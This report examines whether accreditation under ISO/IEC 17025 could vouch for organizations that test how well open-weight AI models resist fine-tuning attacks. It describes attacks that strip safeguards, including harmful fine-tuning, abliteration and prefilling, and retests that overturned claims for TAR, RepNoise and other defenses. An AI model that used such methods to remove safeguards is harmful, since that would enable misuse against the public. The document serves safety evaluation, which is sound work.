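# Accrediting the competence of organizations that test fine-tuning resistance

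## Why a verdict on fine-tuning resistance depends on the tester

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and change. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, for any purpose, without the developer's knowledge. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, do research on it and adapt it to languages and trades that the developer neglected. But a developer who releases weights cannot take them back, whereas one who keeps a model closed can still open it later. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional.

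Some developers and policymakers want evidence, before a model is released, that its protections against misuse will survive deliberate attempts to remove them. This evidence comes from testers, organizations that attack the model and report the result. Other industries check their testers through accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognizes that an organization is competent to do a stated kind of work. Whether accreditation could work here depends on what makes a test of fine-tuning resistance trustworthy.

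### Fine-tuning and the safeguards it removes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of new examples, for instance to teach it the vocabulary of a profession. A fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure to remove a safeguard, meaning a property that the developer trained into the weights to stop harmful use. Filters that screen a user's questions and the model's answers do not count as safeguards here, because they sit outside the weights and anyone who has the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its December 2026 release policy around this fact. When it plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the guardrails that surround its online service, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

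Developers use two main kinds of safeguard. The first is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still contain the explanation, so an attacker only needs to make it stop refusing. The second is to keep the model from having hazardous knowledge, either by leaving hazardous text out of the training data or by applying an "unlearning" method meant to erase the knowledge from a finished model. If the model really lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it.

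Both kinds have a mixed record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques that aim to make open-weight models resist misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more encouraging result: filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and much less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity. It also doesn't stop a model from using a hazardous document that a user supplies with a question. Unlearning is less promising, since Tse and colleagues report that it tends to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

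Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defense can at most make the work onerous. Fine-tuning resistance is therefore a matter of degree, defined by how well a safeguard survives attacks within a stated budget and a stated set of methods. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare it to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools. The budget also has to be realistic. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

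### What a tester does

A tester attacks the model, measures how harmful it has become, and checks that it is still useful. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale. They ran nine kinds of attack, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defenses against tampering. For every pairing of model and attack, they searched 40 combinations of training settings. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. They discarded results in which the attack lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful remaining result for each model. This worst case scored above 0.74 for all 21 models.

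The usefulness check is needed because careless fine-tuning can wreck a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost usefulness, they obtained models that scored as harmful but may have been unable to help anyone do harm. A tester who skipped the check could report that a safeguard had failed when fine-tuning had only damaged the model.

When a safeguard works by removing knowledge from a model, testers usually measure it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security that stands in for knowledge of weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The tester fine-tunes the model and checks whether its score rises back toward that of the same model without the safeguard. The model's usefulness also matters here, this time as a check on the developer,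 since Qi and colleagues found that a model with one such safeguard often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions about biology.

Even for a single standard attack, the tester must choose the training data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and trying every combination would be impractical. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers do not yet generally understand which configurations a test needs and which are redundant. Two testers who follow the same outline may therefore run attacks of very different strength.

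### Why a failed attack proves little

If a tester breaks a safeguard, the altered model is the proof. Others can run it, score its answers, check its usefulness and repeat the training. They don't need to know how good the tester is, because even a clumsy attack that works shows that the safeguard can fail within the budget.

An attack can fail because the safeguard withstood it, or because the tester picked poor settings, stopped too early or didn't know the method that would have worked. In either case, the report will list the safeguard as not broken. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in its guidance on outside assessments that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that even expert teams might miss new methods of attack. Its list of common flaws in safety reasoning includes treating absence of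 evidence as evidence of absence.

There are signs that the verdict depends on who runs the test. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, while the best resistance that outside attackers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Qi and colleagues overturned favorable results for two published safeguards with only small changes to the original attacks.

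The people who attack a model after its release also have an advantage over the tester, who gets one engagement with an end date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. But they don't need either, because, as Tse and colleagues note, one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everybody else to download. An attack the tester missed therefore matters as soon as a single group finds it.

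### How much "not broken" is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on the problem. Let *b* be the share of submitted safeguards that an attacker could break within the stated budget, and let *d* be the tester's detection rate, the share of those breakable safeguards that the tester does break. Assume also that the tester never reports a truly resistant safeguard as broken, which is reasonable if others can repeat every successful attack and the usefulness check is sound. Then

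P(breakable | "not broken") = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)].

Suppose developers submit 1,000 safeguards, of which 900 are breakable. A tester who detects 80% of the breakable safeguards breaks 720 and misses 180. The 100 resistant safeguards also survive, so 280 receive the verdict "not broken", and 180 of those (64%) are breakable. A tester who detects 95% misses only 45, so 45 of the 145 survivors (31%) are breakable. With a detection rate of 50%, the figure is 82%, not much lower than the 90% expected without a test.

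| Tester's detection rate | Chance that a "not broken" safeguard is breakable, if 90% of submissions are | The same, if 50% of submissions are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

The rule is easier to remember as odds. Before the test, the odds are nine to one that a safeguard is breakable, and a verdict of "not broken" multiplies them by the tester's miss rate. A miss rate of 20% lowers them to 1.8 to one, which is the same 64% chance as before. To lower the chance that the safeguard is breakable to less than 10%, the tester would have to catch nearly 99% of breakable safeguards.

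A second tester helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. If two testers each miss 20% of breakable safeguards and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, and the chance that a safeguard which survived both is breakable drops to about 26%. But testers who rely on the same public toolkit will tend to miss the same things, so the second adds little.

A starting figure of 90% breakable does not look too pessimistic, given that Hossain and colleagues broke 21 models out of 21. However, most of those were ordinary releases that nobody had built to resist fine-tuning, and a developer who pays for a test may well submit something stronger. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because it can't be worked out from a tester's own record of verdicts. A tester who breaks 72% of submissions could be catching 80% of the breakable safeguards in a batch where 90% are breakable, or all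 of them in a batch where only 72% are. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which safeguards were breakable by some means other than the tester's result.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

Other industries have separate names for the steps between a test and a public assurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, and a test report covers only that. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stresses that testing supplies information on which someone may later base a statement of conformity, and is not itself such a statement.

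Certification is a statement that a product meets specified requirements, made by a body independent of both the maker and the user. That body reviews the evidence, makes the decision and issues a certificate. When the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration. Accreditation applies to organizations. An outside body attests that a tester or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities.

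The tester examines the model, the certifier examines the tester's report, and the accreditation body examines the tester and the certifier. Each level has its own standard: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance and may also be assessed by their peers. One organization can hold two of these roles. In Carnahan and Phelps' example, the US workplace safety agency requires the private laboratories it recognizes to meet the standards for both testing and certifying. ISO helps write the standards but does not certify anyone.

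Most of this chain is missing for fine-tuning resistance. A certifier would need a specified requirement, for example that a harm score stay under a fixed limit after any attack from a listed set of methods at a listed cost. But Hossain and colleagues found no standard approach to evaluating such resistance when they built their own. The Frontier Model Forum describes accreditation standards for outside assessors as still at an early stage.

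Developers' current practice is closer to declaration. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that the company had maliciously fine-tuned its own gpt-oss model to see how capable it could become in biology and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar fine-tuning study of the company's Inkling models, alongside tests by four outside organizations. At DeepSeek, an internal committee must approve the release of weights in the higher risk tiers. Using outside testers does not by itself make the work independent. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an external body still counts as the provider's own if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

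### Competence, independence and a valid measure

A tester can be independent without being competent. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another party's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, and it treats competence separately. A university group with no ties to the developer and no stake in the result may try three learning rates, fail to break the safeguard and honestly report that it held. The developer's own engineers, who know how the safeguard works and where it is likely to be weak, might break it in an afternoon, but they also have the most to lose by doing so. Few outsiders have both the independence and the skill. The Frontier Model Forum says that people who combine deep knowledge of a hazardous field with rigorous methods for drawing out a model's abilities are scarce.

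Skill doesn't help much if the tester uses the wrong measure. Qi and colleagues examined a model from which a safeguard had supposedly removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On WMDP questions in their standard format, it scored about 25%, the level of guessing. When they put the same questions in the underlying model's intended chat format and had people or another model read the answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A tester who relied on the standard format could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Harm scores also have limits. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in StrongREJECT after tampering correlated with increases in three other harm measures at between 0.54 and 0.71. That is decent agreement, but a safeguard could still look broken on one measure and intact on another.

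In the arithmetic above, the detection rate falls when attacks are weak, when the measure is insensitive, or when the tester would rather not find anything. Rules on ownership and payment can reduce a conflict of interest, and comparing several measures on the same model can expose a poor one, but neither shows whether the tester knows how to attack.

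## How much results change when the same safeguard is attacked again

Nobody can work out a tester's detection rate from the tester's own verdicts, but researchers can attack an already tested safeguard again with one thing changed and see whether the verdict stays the same. Several groups have done this since late 2024, some changing only the order of the training examples and others changing the size of the attack or the whole method. They have often found that verdicts of "not broken" were wrong.

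### The same attack with a different random seed

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance. The software normally shuffles the training examples before it starts, and a different order leads to different final weights. A number called the random seed determines the order. Most test plans would treat two runs that differ only in their seeds as the same attack.

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reran published attacks on two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. With RepNoise, a developer trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, which should leave little for an attacker to recover. With TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), proposed by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the developer simulates many short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model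 until the safeguard withstands them. Qi and colleagues chose these two because their designers had stated clearly which attacks the safeguards should withstand and what would count as failure.

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the original model, code, data, settings and measure of harm. The original code didn't shuffle the examples, so every run gave the same result. They turned shuffling on and ran the attack with five random seeds. At two of the learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights), the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the same attack on a model without RepNoise. The original paper's score fell within the range of the five runs, so it was measured correctly, but it was only one result from a wide range.

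The TAR results changed more. The safeguard was supposed to keep a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from using hazardous biology knowledge. Before any attack, the model scored about 25% on the biology part of WMDP, which is the score expected from guessing. The original paper had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third brought the score back only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times. The most successful run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR. Again, the original figures fell within the range of the repeated runs.

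### The TAR authors' explanation

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper that they had set different seeds for their tests, but standard data-loading software had silently replaced them with a default. As a result, every order of examples used in testing had already been used to train the safeguard. After correcting the fault, they saw the same variability as Qi and colleagues in attacks of 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights on one batch of examples. In attacks of 500 steps, the safeguard held fairly consistently whatever the order.

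The claims narrowed accordingly. According to Qi and colleagues, the claim in the first version was resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. In the later abstract the figure is hundreds of steps, and the results cover up to 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps, with each result averaged over three seeds.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained much of the biology the safeguard was meant to suppress. They say this is why the first released model could answer hazardous questions in chat format without any fine-tuning. A model retrained on cleaned data no longer had this weakness.

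A single fault can undermine a test of 28 attacks if all of them share it. Any tester who used the same data-loading software could have made the same mistake, however well it documented its procedures. Qi and colleagues also point out that one of the original paper's own attacks had already largely broken TAR, which the paper's headline claim did not reflect. That attack used a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

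Averaging over seeds is better than relying on a single run, but the average is the wrong measure of security because an attacker can keep the best run. If one run in three brings the score back to 60% and the other two leave it at 25%, the average is 37%. That looks like a safeguard that mostly held, even though the attacker would have a model that scores 60%.

### How repeated runs add up

Let *p* be the chance that one run of an attack breaks a particular safeguard. The run fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

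P(at least one success in *k* runs) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.3, the chance of success rises from 30% with one run to 83% with five.

| Chance that one run succeeds | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |

If every breakable safeguard had the same *p*, these percentages would be the tester's detection rate. In the earlier example, 90% of submitted safeguards are breakable. If *p* is 0.3, the chance that a safeguard is breakable is still 86% after one failed run and 60% after five. Even 60% is too high to justify releasing weights that nobody can take back.

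By the same formula, an attack that fails in all five runs could still succeed up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Forty failed runs lower that limit to 7%. Forty runs may cost more than a tester wants to spend, but the cost would not deter a determined attacker, since Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning cost tens of dollars. A calibration laboratory would include this spread between runs in its measurement uncertainty. A report on fine-tuning resistance that gives one number from one run omits it.

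### A ranking that rested on one seed

Single runs are still common. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defense called BECON, which aims to flatten and distort the loss landscape for harmful fine-tuning. Its main open-weight comparison used one seed to save computing time. RepNoise did better than BECON in some settings, and an appendix repeats two of these with further seeds. The harm score is the percentage of 699 malicious questions for which an automatic classifier flags the model's answer as harmful, so lower is better for the defender.

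| Attack setting | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the data | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 passes through the data | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Raised learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Raised learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

In both settings, RepNoise looks like the better defense on the first seed and the worse one on each of the others. A different sample of 699 questions would typically move such a score by only about two points, so the jump from 9.6 to 46.2 comes from the training run. The means are also misleading. They are almost equal at the raised learning rate, but an attacker who trained three times and kept the most harmful model would reach 46 against RepNoise and only 34 against BECON.

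Nguyen and colleagues did extra runs only in two settings, which they chose because RepNoise had beaten their own method, BECON, there. A setting that BECON had won on one seed might be just as fragile. Researchers are naturally more likely to check a disappointing result than a pleasing one. A developer that tests its own safeguard may be tempted to do the same, as may a tester that hopes for more work from that developer.

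### Weak and strong attacks

Changes of software and settings can matter as much as changes of seed. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original training programs with a widely used one from the company Hugging Face, the attacks on both safeguards became more reliable. They also found that some attacks on TAR kept failing because the training became unstable within its first few steps, apparently due to very large updates caused by the safeguard. A small change to how the learning rate varied over the run fixed this, and the attack then worked consistently. A tester who had not investigated the failures would have counted them as evidence that the safeguard worked.

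Hossain and colleagues searched widely for attack settings, which made their attacks less dependent on such luck. A method that combines harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt gave the highest harm score on 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used it alone would have understated the worst case for the other seven. The error would usually have been small, because the six methods that fine-tuned on harmful data had average harm scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Most of the 21 models had no special protection against fine-tuning, and almost any competent attack works against such models.

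The strength of the attack matters much more once a defense has some effect. Hossain and colleagues noted that the designers of several defenses had planned for weaker attackers, so they built a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They searched for its most effective settings on each unprotected model and tuned the defenses to resist it. Then they attacked the protected models at both strengths, searching for the most effective settings again each time.

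Booster, one of the defenses, trains a model so that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker as little as possible. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster lowered the harm score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 out of 1. After the strong attack, every combination of model and defense in the experiment scored at least 0.82. Two testers could therefore follow their procedures correctly on the same tuned Booster model and reach opposite conclusions. The tester using the weakened attack would report that the model was nearly harmless, while the tester using the strong attack would report that its safeguard had failed.

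The 0.07 also reflects that the defense had been fitted to that attack. Tamirisa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a troublesome two-stage attack to the ones TAR simulates in training. Hazardous biology scores after that kind of attack fell from 59% to 30%. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses, but it also means that a tester who works through the developer's published list of attacks will mostly measure what the developer prepared for.

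Changing only the length of an attack can reverse the verdict on a safeguard. In a single-seed comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, BECON had a harm score of 1% after five passes through the harmful data and 3% after ten. A tester who stopped there would have had no sign that the score would reach 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. After 100 passes, the longest setting, BECON, RepNoise and TAR all scored between 52% and 56%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

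*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) argues for measuring a model's behavior throughout the fine-tuning run, whereas most evaluations measure it only before and after. Its software computes a summary measure, the tamper resistance integral, for comparing models over the whole attack. A certifier would probably also need the underlying curve, because a single figure could hide the point at which a safeguard fails.

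Attack length also accounts for part of the gap that Casper and colleagues observed between defenders' claims, which run to thousands of steps or examples, and the several hundred steps that outside attackers have confirmed. The drop in TAR's figure from 5,000 steps to hundreds fits this pattern. Step counts can mislead, though, because a step may process one example or a hundred. Most of the TAR tests used batches of 64 examples, so 500 steps processed 32,000 examples. A defense reported to "fail after 500 steps" may therefore have been trained on more harmful data than one reported to "withstand 10,000 examples". A stated budget needs the number of steps, the number of examples, and the number of separate runs the tester allowed itself.

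### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

In the attacks described so far, the attacker always trained the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two known techniques that work without training and take little compute. Abliteration finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

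The targets were Llama models protected by either a version of TAR that protects refusals or SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities. Without an attack, the protected 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests in five of six comparisons. After abliteration, the rate across three sets of harmful requests was 73% to 96% for SEAM and 26% to 62% for TAR.

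These attacks involved no fine-tuning, so the results don't contradict a claim of fine-tuning resistance. A tester could truthfully report that SEAM had survived every fine-tuning attack in its plan, but a reader who concluded that the weights were safe to publish would be badly wrong. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem in three models, one with a self-destructive safeguard, and recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before release. A scheme that approves testers only for fine-tuning attacks would leave out the attacks that a sensible attacker tries first.

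Kuo and colleagues also measured how success grows with the number of attempts, which tests the formula for repeated runs. They had 96 versions of the abliteration attack and counted a harmful request as answered if any version they tried produced a harmful answer. The table compares their results for SEAM on one set of requests with what the formula predicts from a 4% chance of success per attempt. The last column shows their results when they used the versions that had worked best on separate requests.

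| Versions tried | Picked at random | Formula with *p* = 4% | Picked after a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 58% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% | 69% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% | 70% |
| 20 | 39% | 56% | 72% |
| All 96 | 73% | 98% | 73% |

The formula's prediction is close for five attempts but far too high for 96. It assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but many versions of the attack work on some requests and none work on others. When the chance varies like this, repeated attempts raise the success rate less than the formula predicts. The same applies to rerunning an attack with different seeds. If an attack has no chance against a particular safeguard, running it a hundred times will produce only failures and won't show whether a better attack would succeed.

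The last column is more informative about competence. One version picked after a trial did better than 20 picked at random. The strength of a test therefore depends on how well the tester chooses versions, and the number of attempts in a test report is a poor guide to it.

Even within this paper, the setup made a large difference. In the first experiment, abliteration succeeded on 26% of requests against TAR. In a later experiment with five defenses, it succeeded on 83%, with the same underlying model and requests from the same source but a separate setup. A reader who saw only the first experiment could reasonably have thought TAR was a fairly good defense.

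### Setups compared, but rarely organizations

These studies show that ordinary choices can reverse a verdict. They give much less evidence of how often real testers make the bad choices, because in most of them a single team ran both the weak attack and the strong one. Hossain and colleagues, for example, weakened their attack on purpose, so the 0.07 was not an organization's honest best effort.

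The closest thing to a comparison between organizations is work by Qi and colleagues, who overturned results that another team had published in good faith. But they started with that team's code, settings and scores, and they chose which safeguards to attack. A tester who meets a new safeguard before release may have none of these advantages. Successful attacks are also easier to publish than failed ones. If three other groups had attacked TAR and failed, they might well not have published, and the published record would make outside attackers look more capable than they are.

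The strong attacks don't have a known detection rate either. The search used by Hossain and colleagues broke 21 models out of 21, but these were not a random sample of breakable safeguards. Only five had added defenses, and none was larger than about 8 billion parameters. If the sample had been random, the result would show with 95% confidence that the search misses fewer than about 13% of breakable safeguards. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters also succeeded, but those models had no special protection. It is unknown how the same search would do against a safeguard that yields only to an unusual attack.

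*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that prompt-based tests can only set a lower bound on a model's worst behavior. Fine-tuning tests have the same limitation, because a better attacker might always find worse behavior. Measuring how far a tester falls short of a better attacker would require several organizations to attack the same weights on the same budget, without knowing the answer in advance. They could use some of the safeguards that these studies broke. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

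## What an ISO/IEC 17025 assessment examines

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The current edition (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation that apply to organizations of any size that do laboratory work, so a five-person team that runs fine-tuning attacks could in principle seek accreditation. A handful of clauses determine whether the assessment would expose a team that carries out these attacks badly.

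### From application to accreditation

*NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes the procedure at the US government's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). The laboratory applies for a scope, the list of tests it wants recognition for, and sends its organization chart and management documents. NVLAP picks assessors whose knowledge fits the scope, and the laboratory may object to anyone with a conflict of interest. The assessors read the documents first, and NVLAP can require corrections before it schedules a visit.

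The visit usually takes one to five days. The assessors work through a checklist, inspect records and equipment, interview staff and may watch them carry out tests. They record every unmet requirement as a "nonconformity", and the laboratory has 30 days to respond with an analysis of the cause and evidence of a fix. NVLAP grants accreditation only when the laboratory has resolved every nonconformity. Assessors return during the first year and every two years after that. NVLAP can also make unannounced visits in between, and can suspend a laboratory that persistently breaks the rules.

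An organization that tests fine-tuning resistance may not be able to apply yet, because NVLAP accredits laboratories only within programs it has set up for particular fields. It creates a program when someone requests one and shows a need for it. NVLAP would also have to find assessors who understand fine-tuning attacks, and testers and developers are competing for the same few people.

Accreditation in one country generally counts in others, because accreditation bodies agree to recognize each other's work. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from the two organizations that ran the global arrangements, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum, and launched its own recognition arrangement. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, the first members included 156 accreditation bodies.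 The UK's accreditor, UKAS, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. This carries a risk in a field without experienced assessors, because a developer could choose a tester from whichever country had the least demanding assessment, and certifiers elsewhere would have little ground for refusing the report.

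### What an assessor would ask

*HOKLAS 007 Annex II* (2021), a checklist from the Hong Kong Accreditation Service (HKAS), restates the standard's clauses as questions for the laboratory. The questions are general enough to apply to a laboratory that tests concrete, so an assessor would have to work out what each one means for fine-tuning attacks.

Clause 4.1 requires the laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality that arise from its ownership, finances, contracts and relationships, and to show how it reduces them. An assessor would want to know how much of the tester's income comes from the developer whose model it is attacking, and who decides when the attack stops. A tester can favor a developer by giving up early, without falsifying anything. Writing down a stopping rule before the first run removes most of that freedom. The standard doesn't require independence. NVLAP accepts manufacturers'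 in-house laboratories, so a developer's own attack team could qualify.

Under clause 6.2, the laboratory must define the competence each job requires, monitor it, and authorize specific people to develop and validate methods. Staff must also be able to judge the significance of deviations. For example, some attacks on the TAR safeguard failed only because training became unstable within a few steps. An assessor could show staff a record of such a run and ask what they would do next. Anyone who would report that the safeguard held shouldn't run attacks unsupervised.

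Clause 6.4 treats software and reference data as equipment. The laboratory must record software versions and verify that equipment works before using it. To detect the fault in the original TAR tests, an assessor would have had to ask for the actual order of the training examples in two runs and check that it differed. A log of random seeds would not have revealed the fault, because the software silently replaced the seeds.

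The tester should also run a positive control, a sample on which the test ought to succeed. The obvious choice is a model with no special protection against fine-tuning. If the full attack fails to make that model harmful, something is wrong with the code, the data or the scoring, and the tester can't conclude anything about the safeguard. But this control is easy to pass. Almost any competent attack worked on ordinary models in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues. A model whose safeguard is difficult but possible to break would be a far better control.

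### Choosing and validating a method of attack

Clause 7.2 probably bears most directly on skill. It requires a laboratory to verify that it can properly perform any standard method it adopts, and to validate any method it develops or modifies, which means producing evidence that the method suits its intended use. Fine-tuning testers would mostly have to validate, because they have no agreed method to adopt. Hossain and colleagues found that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, assumed attackers and reported measures. At least one accreditor, Luxembourg's OLAS, makes completed validation a condition of accreditation in its *A011* guidelines.

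HKAS lists several ways to validate a method, including tests on reference materials, deliberate variation of the settings, and comparison with other methods or laboratories. For a fine-tuning attack, varying the settings means searching learning rates, batch sizes, attack lengths and data mixtures. The assessor should check which part of the searched range produced the most harmful model. If it came from the highest learning rate the tester tried, the range was too narrow, because a higher rate might have produced a more harmful model. Attack length needs the same check, because a defense such as BECON can look sound after ten passes through the data and still fail later.

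Validation also establishes how well a method performs, including its limit of detection, which in chemistry is the smallest amount of a substance that the method can reliably find. The equivalent for a fine-tuning attack would be the strongest safeguard that it reliably breaks. A tester can establish this only by trying the attack on safeguards of known strength.

### Records, checks and reports

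Clause 7.5 requires records that would let someone repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Research papers don't always meet this standard. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports that its fine-tuning attacks were difficult to compare with those in earlier papers because models, data, batch sizes and other settings varied. One 2025 paper had described extensive attacks without giving the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. An assessor could pick an old job from the tester's files and ask the staff to rerun it. The files should also include failed and abandoned runs, because they show how hard the tester tried.

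Clause 7.7 lists methods a laboratory can use to check that its results remain valid, such as replicate tests, reference materials and blind samples. A blind sample is a test item that the staff can't tell apart from ordinary work. In a laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance, a manager might place a model with a known weakness among the customers' models and see whether the attack team finds it.

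The test report must identify the item tested, the method and any deviations from it, and state that the results apply only to that item. For model weights, the tester could identify the file by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Readers could then tell that a favorable report on one version of a model does not cover the next.

Clause 7.10 deals with mistakes discovered later. A tester that found a fault in its training software would have to work out which earlier results the fault affected and, where necessary, notify customers and recall the work. A recall limits the damage in many fields, but here it could come after the developer has already published the weights based on the faulty report.

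### An error band for a worst case

Most laboratories estimate a quantity that has a single value, such as the amount of lead in a water sample. Repeated measurements scatter around that value, and the laboratory reports their average with an error band that narrows with more measurements. Clause 7.6 requires testing laboratories to evaluate this uncertainty, and clause 7.8.3 requires them to report it when it affects whether a result meets a limit.

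A fine-tuning tester looks for the worst result that any attacker within the budget could reach. Variation between runs is not measurement error here, because an attacker can keep the most harmful model. The safeguard discussed earlier yields a score of 60% in one run out of three and 25% in the others. After 90 runs, a laboratory that treated them as repeated measurements would report about 37%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, and further runs would only narrow the margin around that average. If the certifier's limit were 45%, the model would pass comfortably, but an attacker who trained it just five times would have an 87% chance of obtaining the 60% version.

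It makes more sense to start from the highest score the tester found:

worst case = highest score found + gain from more runs + gain from untried attacks ± scoring error.

Neither gain can be negative, so apart from scoring error, the worst case is at least as high as the reported result. The scoring error is often small, around two points on a set of 699 questions. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be slightly too high, but the tester can correct for this by rescoring the top-scoring model on fresh questions.

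The gain from more runs is fairly easy to reason about. Suppose that the tester runs an attack *n* times and an attacker later runs the same attack *m* times, with only the random seeds differing. Each of the *n* + *m* runs is equally likely to be the most harmful, so, ignoring ties,

P(the attacker exceeds the tester's highest score) = *m* / (*n* + *m*).

If the tester stops after five runs and the attacker makes 45, the attacker will do better 90% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, the tester would need nine times as many runs as the attacker. The formula doesn't show how much better the attacker would do, and the difference may be trivial if the safeguard behaves consistently.

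No such formula exists for attacks the tester never tried, because its own runs can't put an upper limit on what a different method would achieve. Clause 7.6.3 partly addresses this. When a test method rules out rigorous evaluation of uncertainty, the laboratory may base its estimate on theory or on practical experience with the method. For example, a tester that had attacked many safeguards of known strength could say that its search usually came within ten points of the known worst case. Without such experience, it could say only that the worst case lies somewhere between the highest score it found and the top of the scale.

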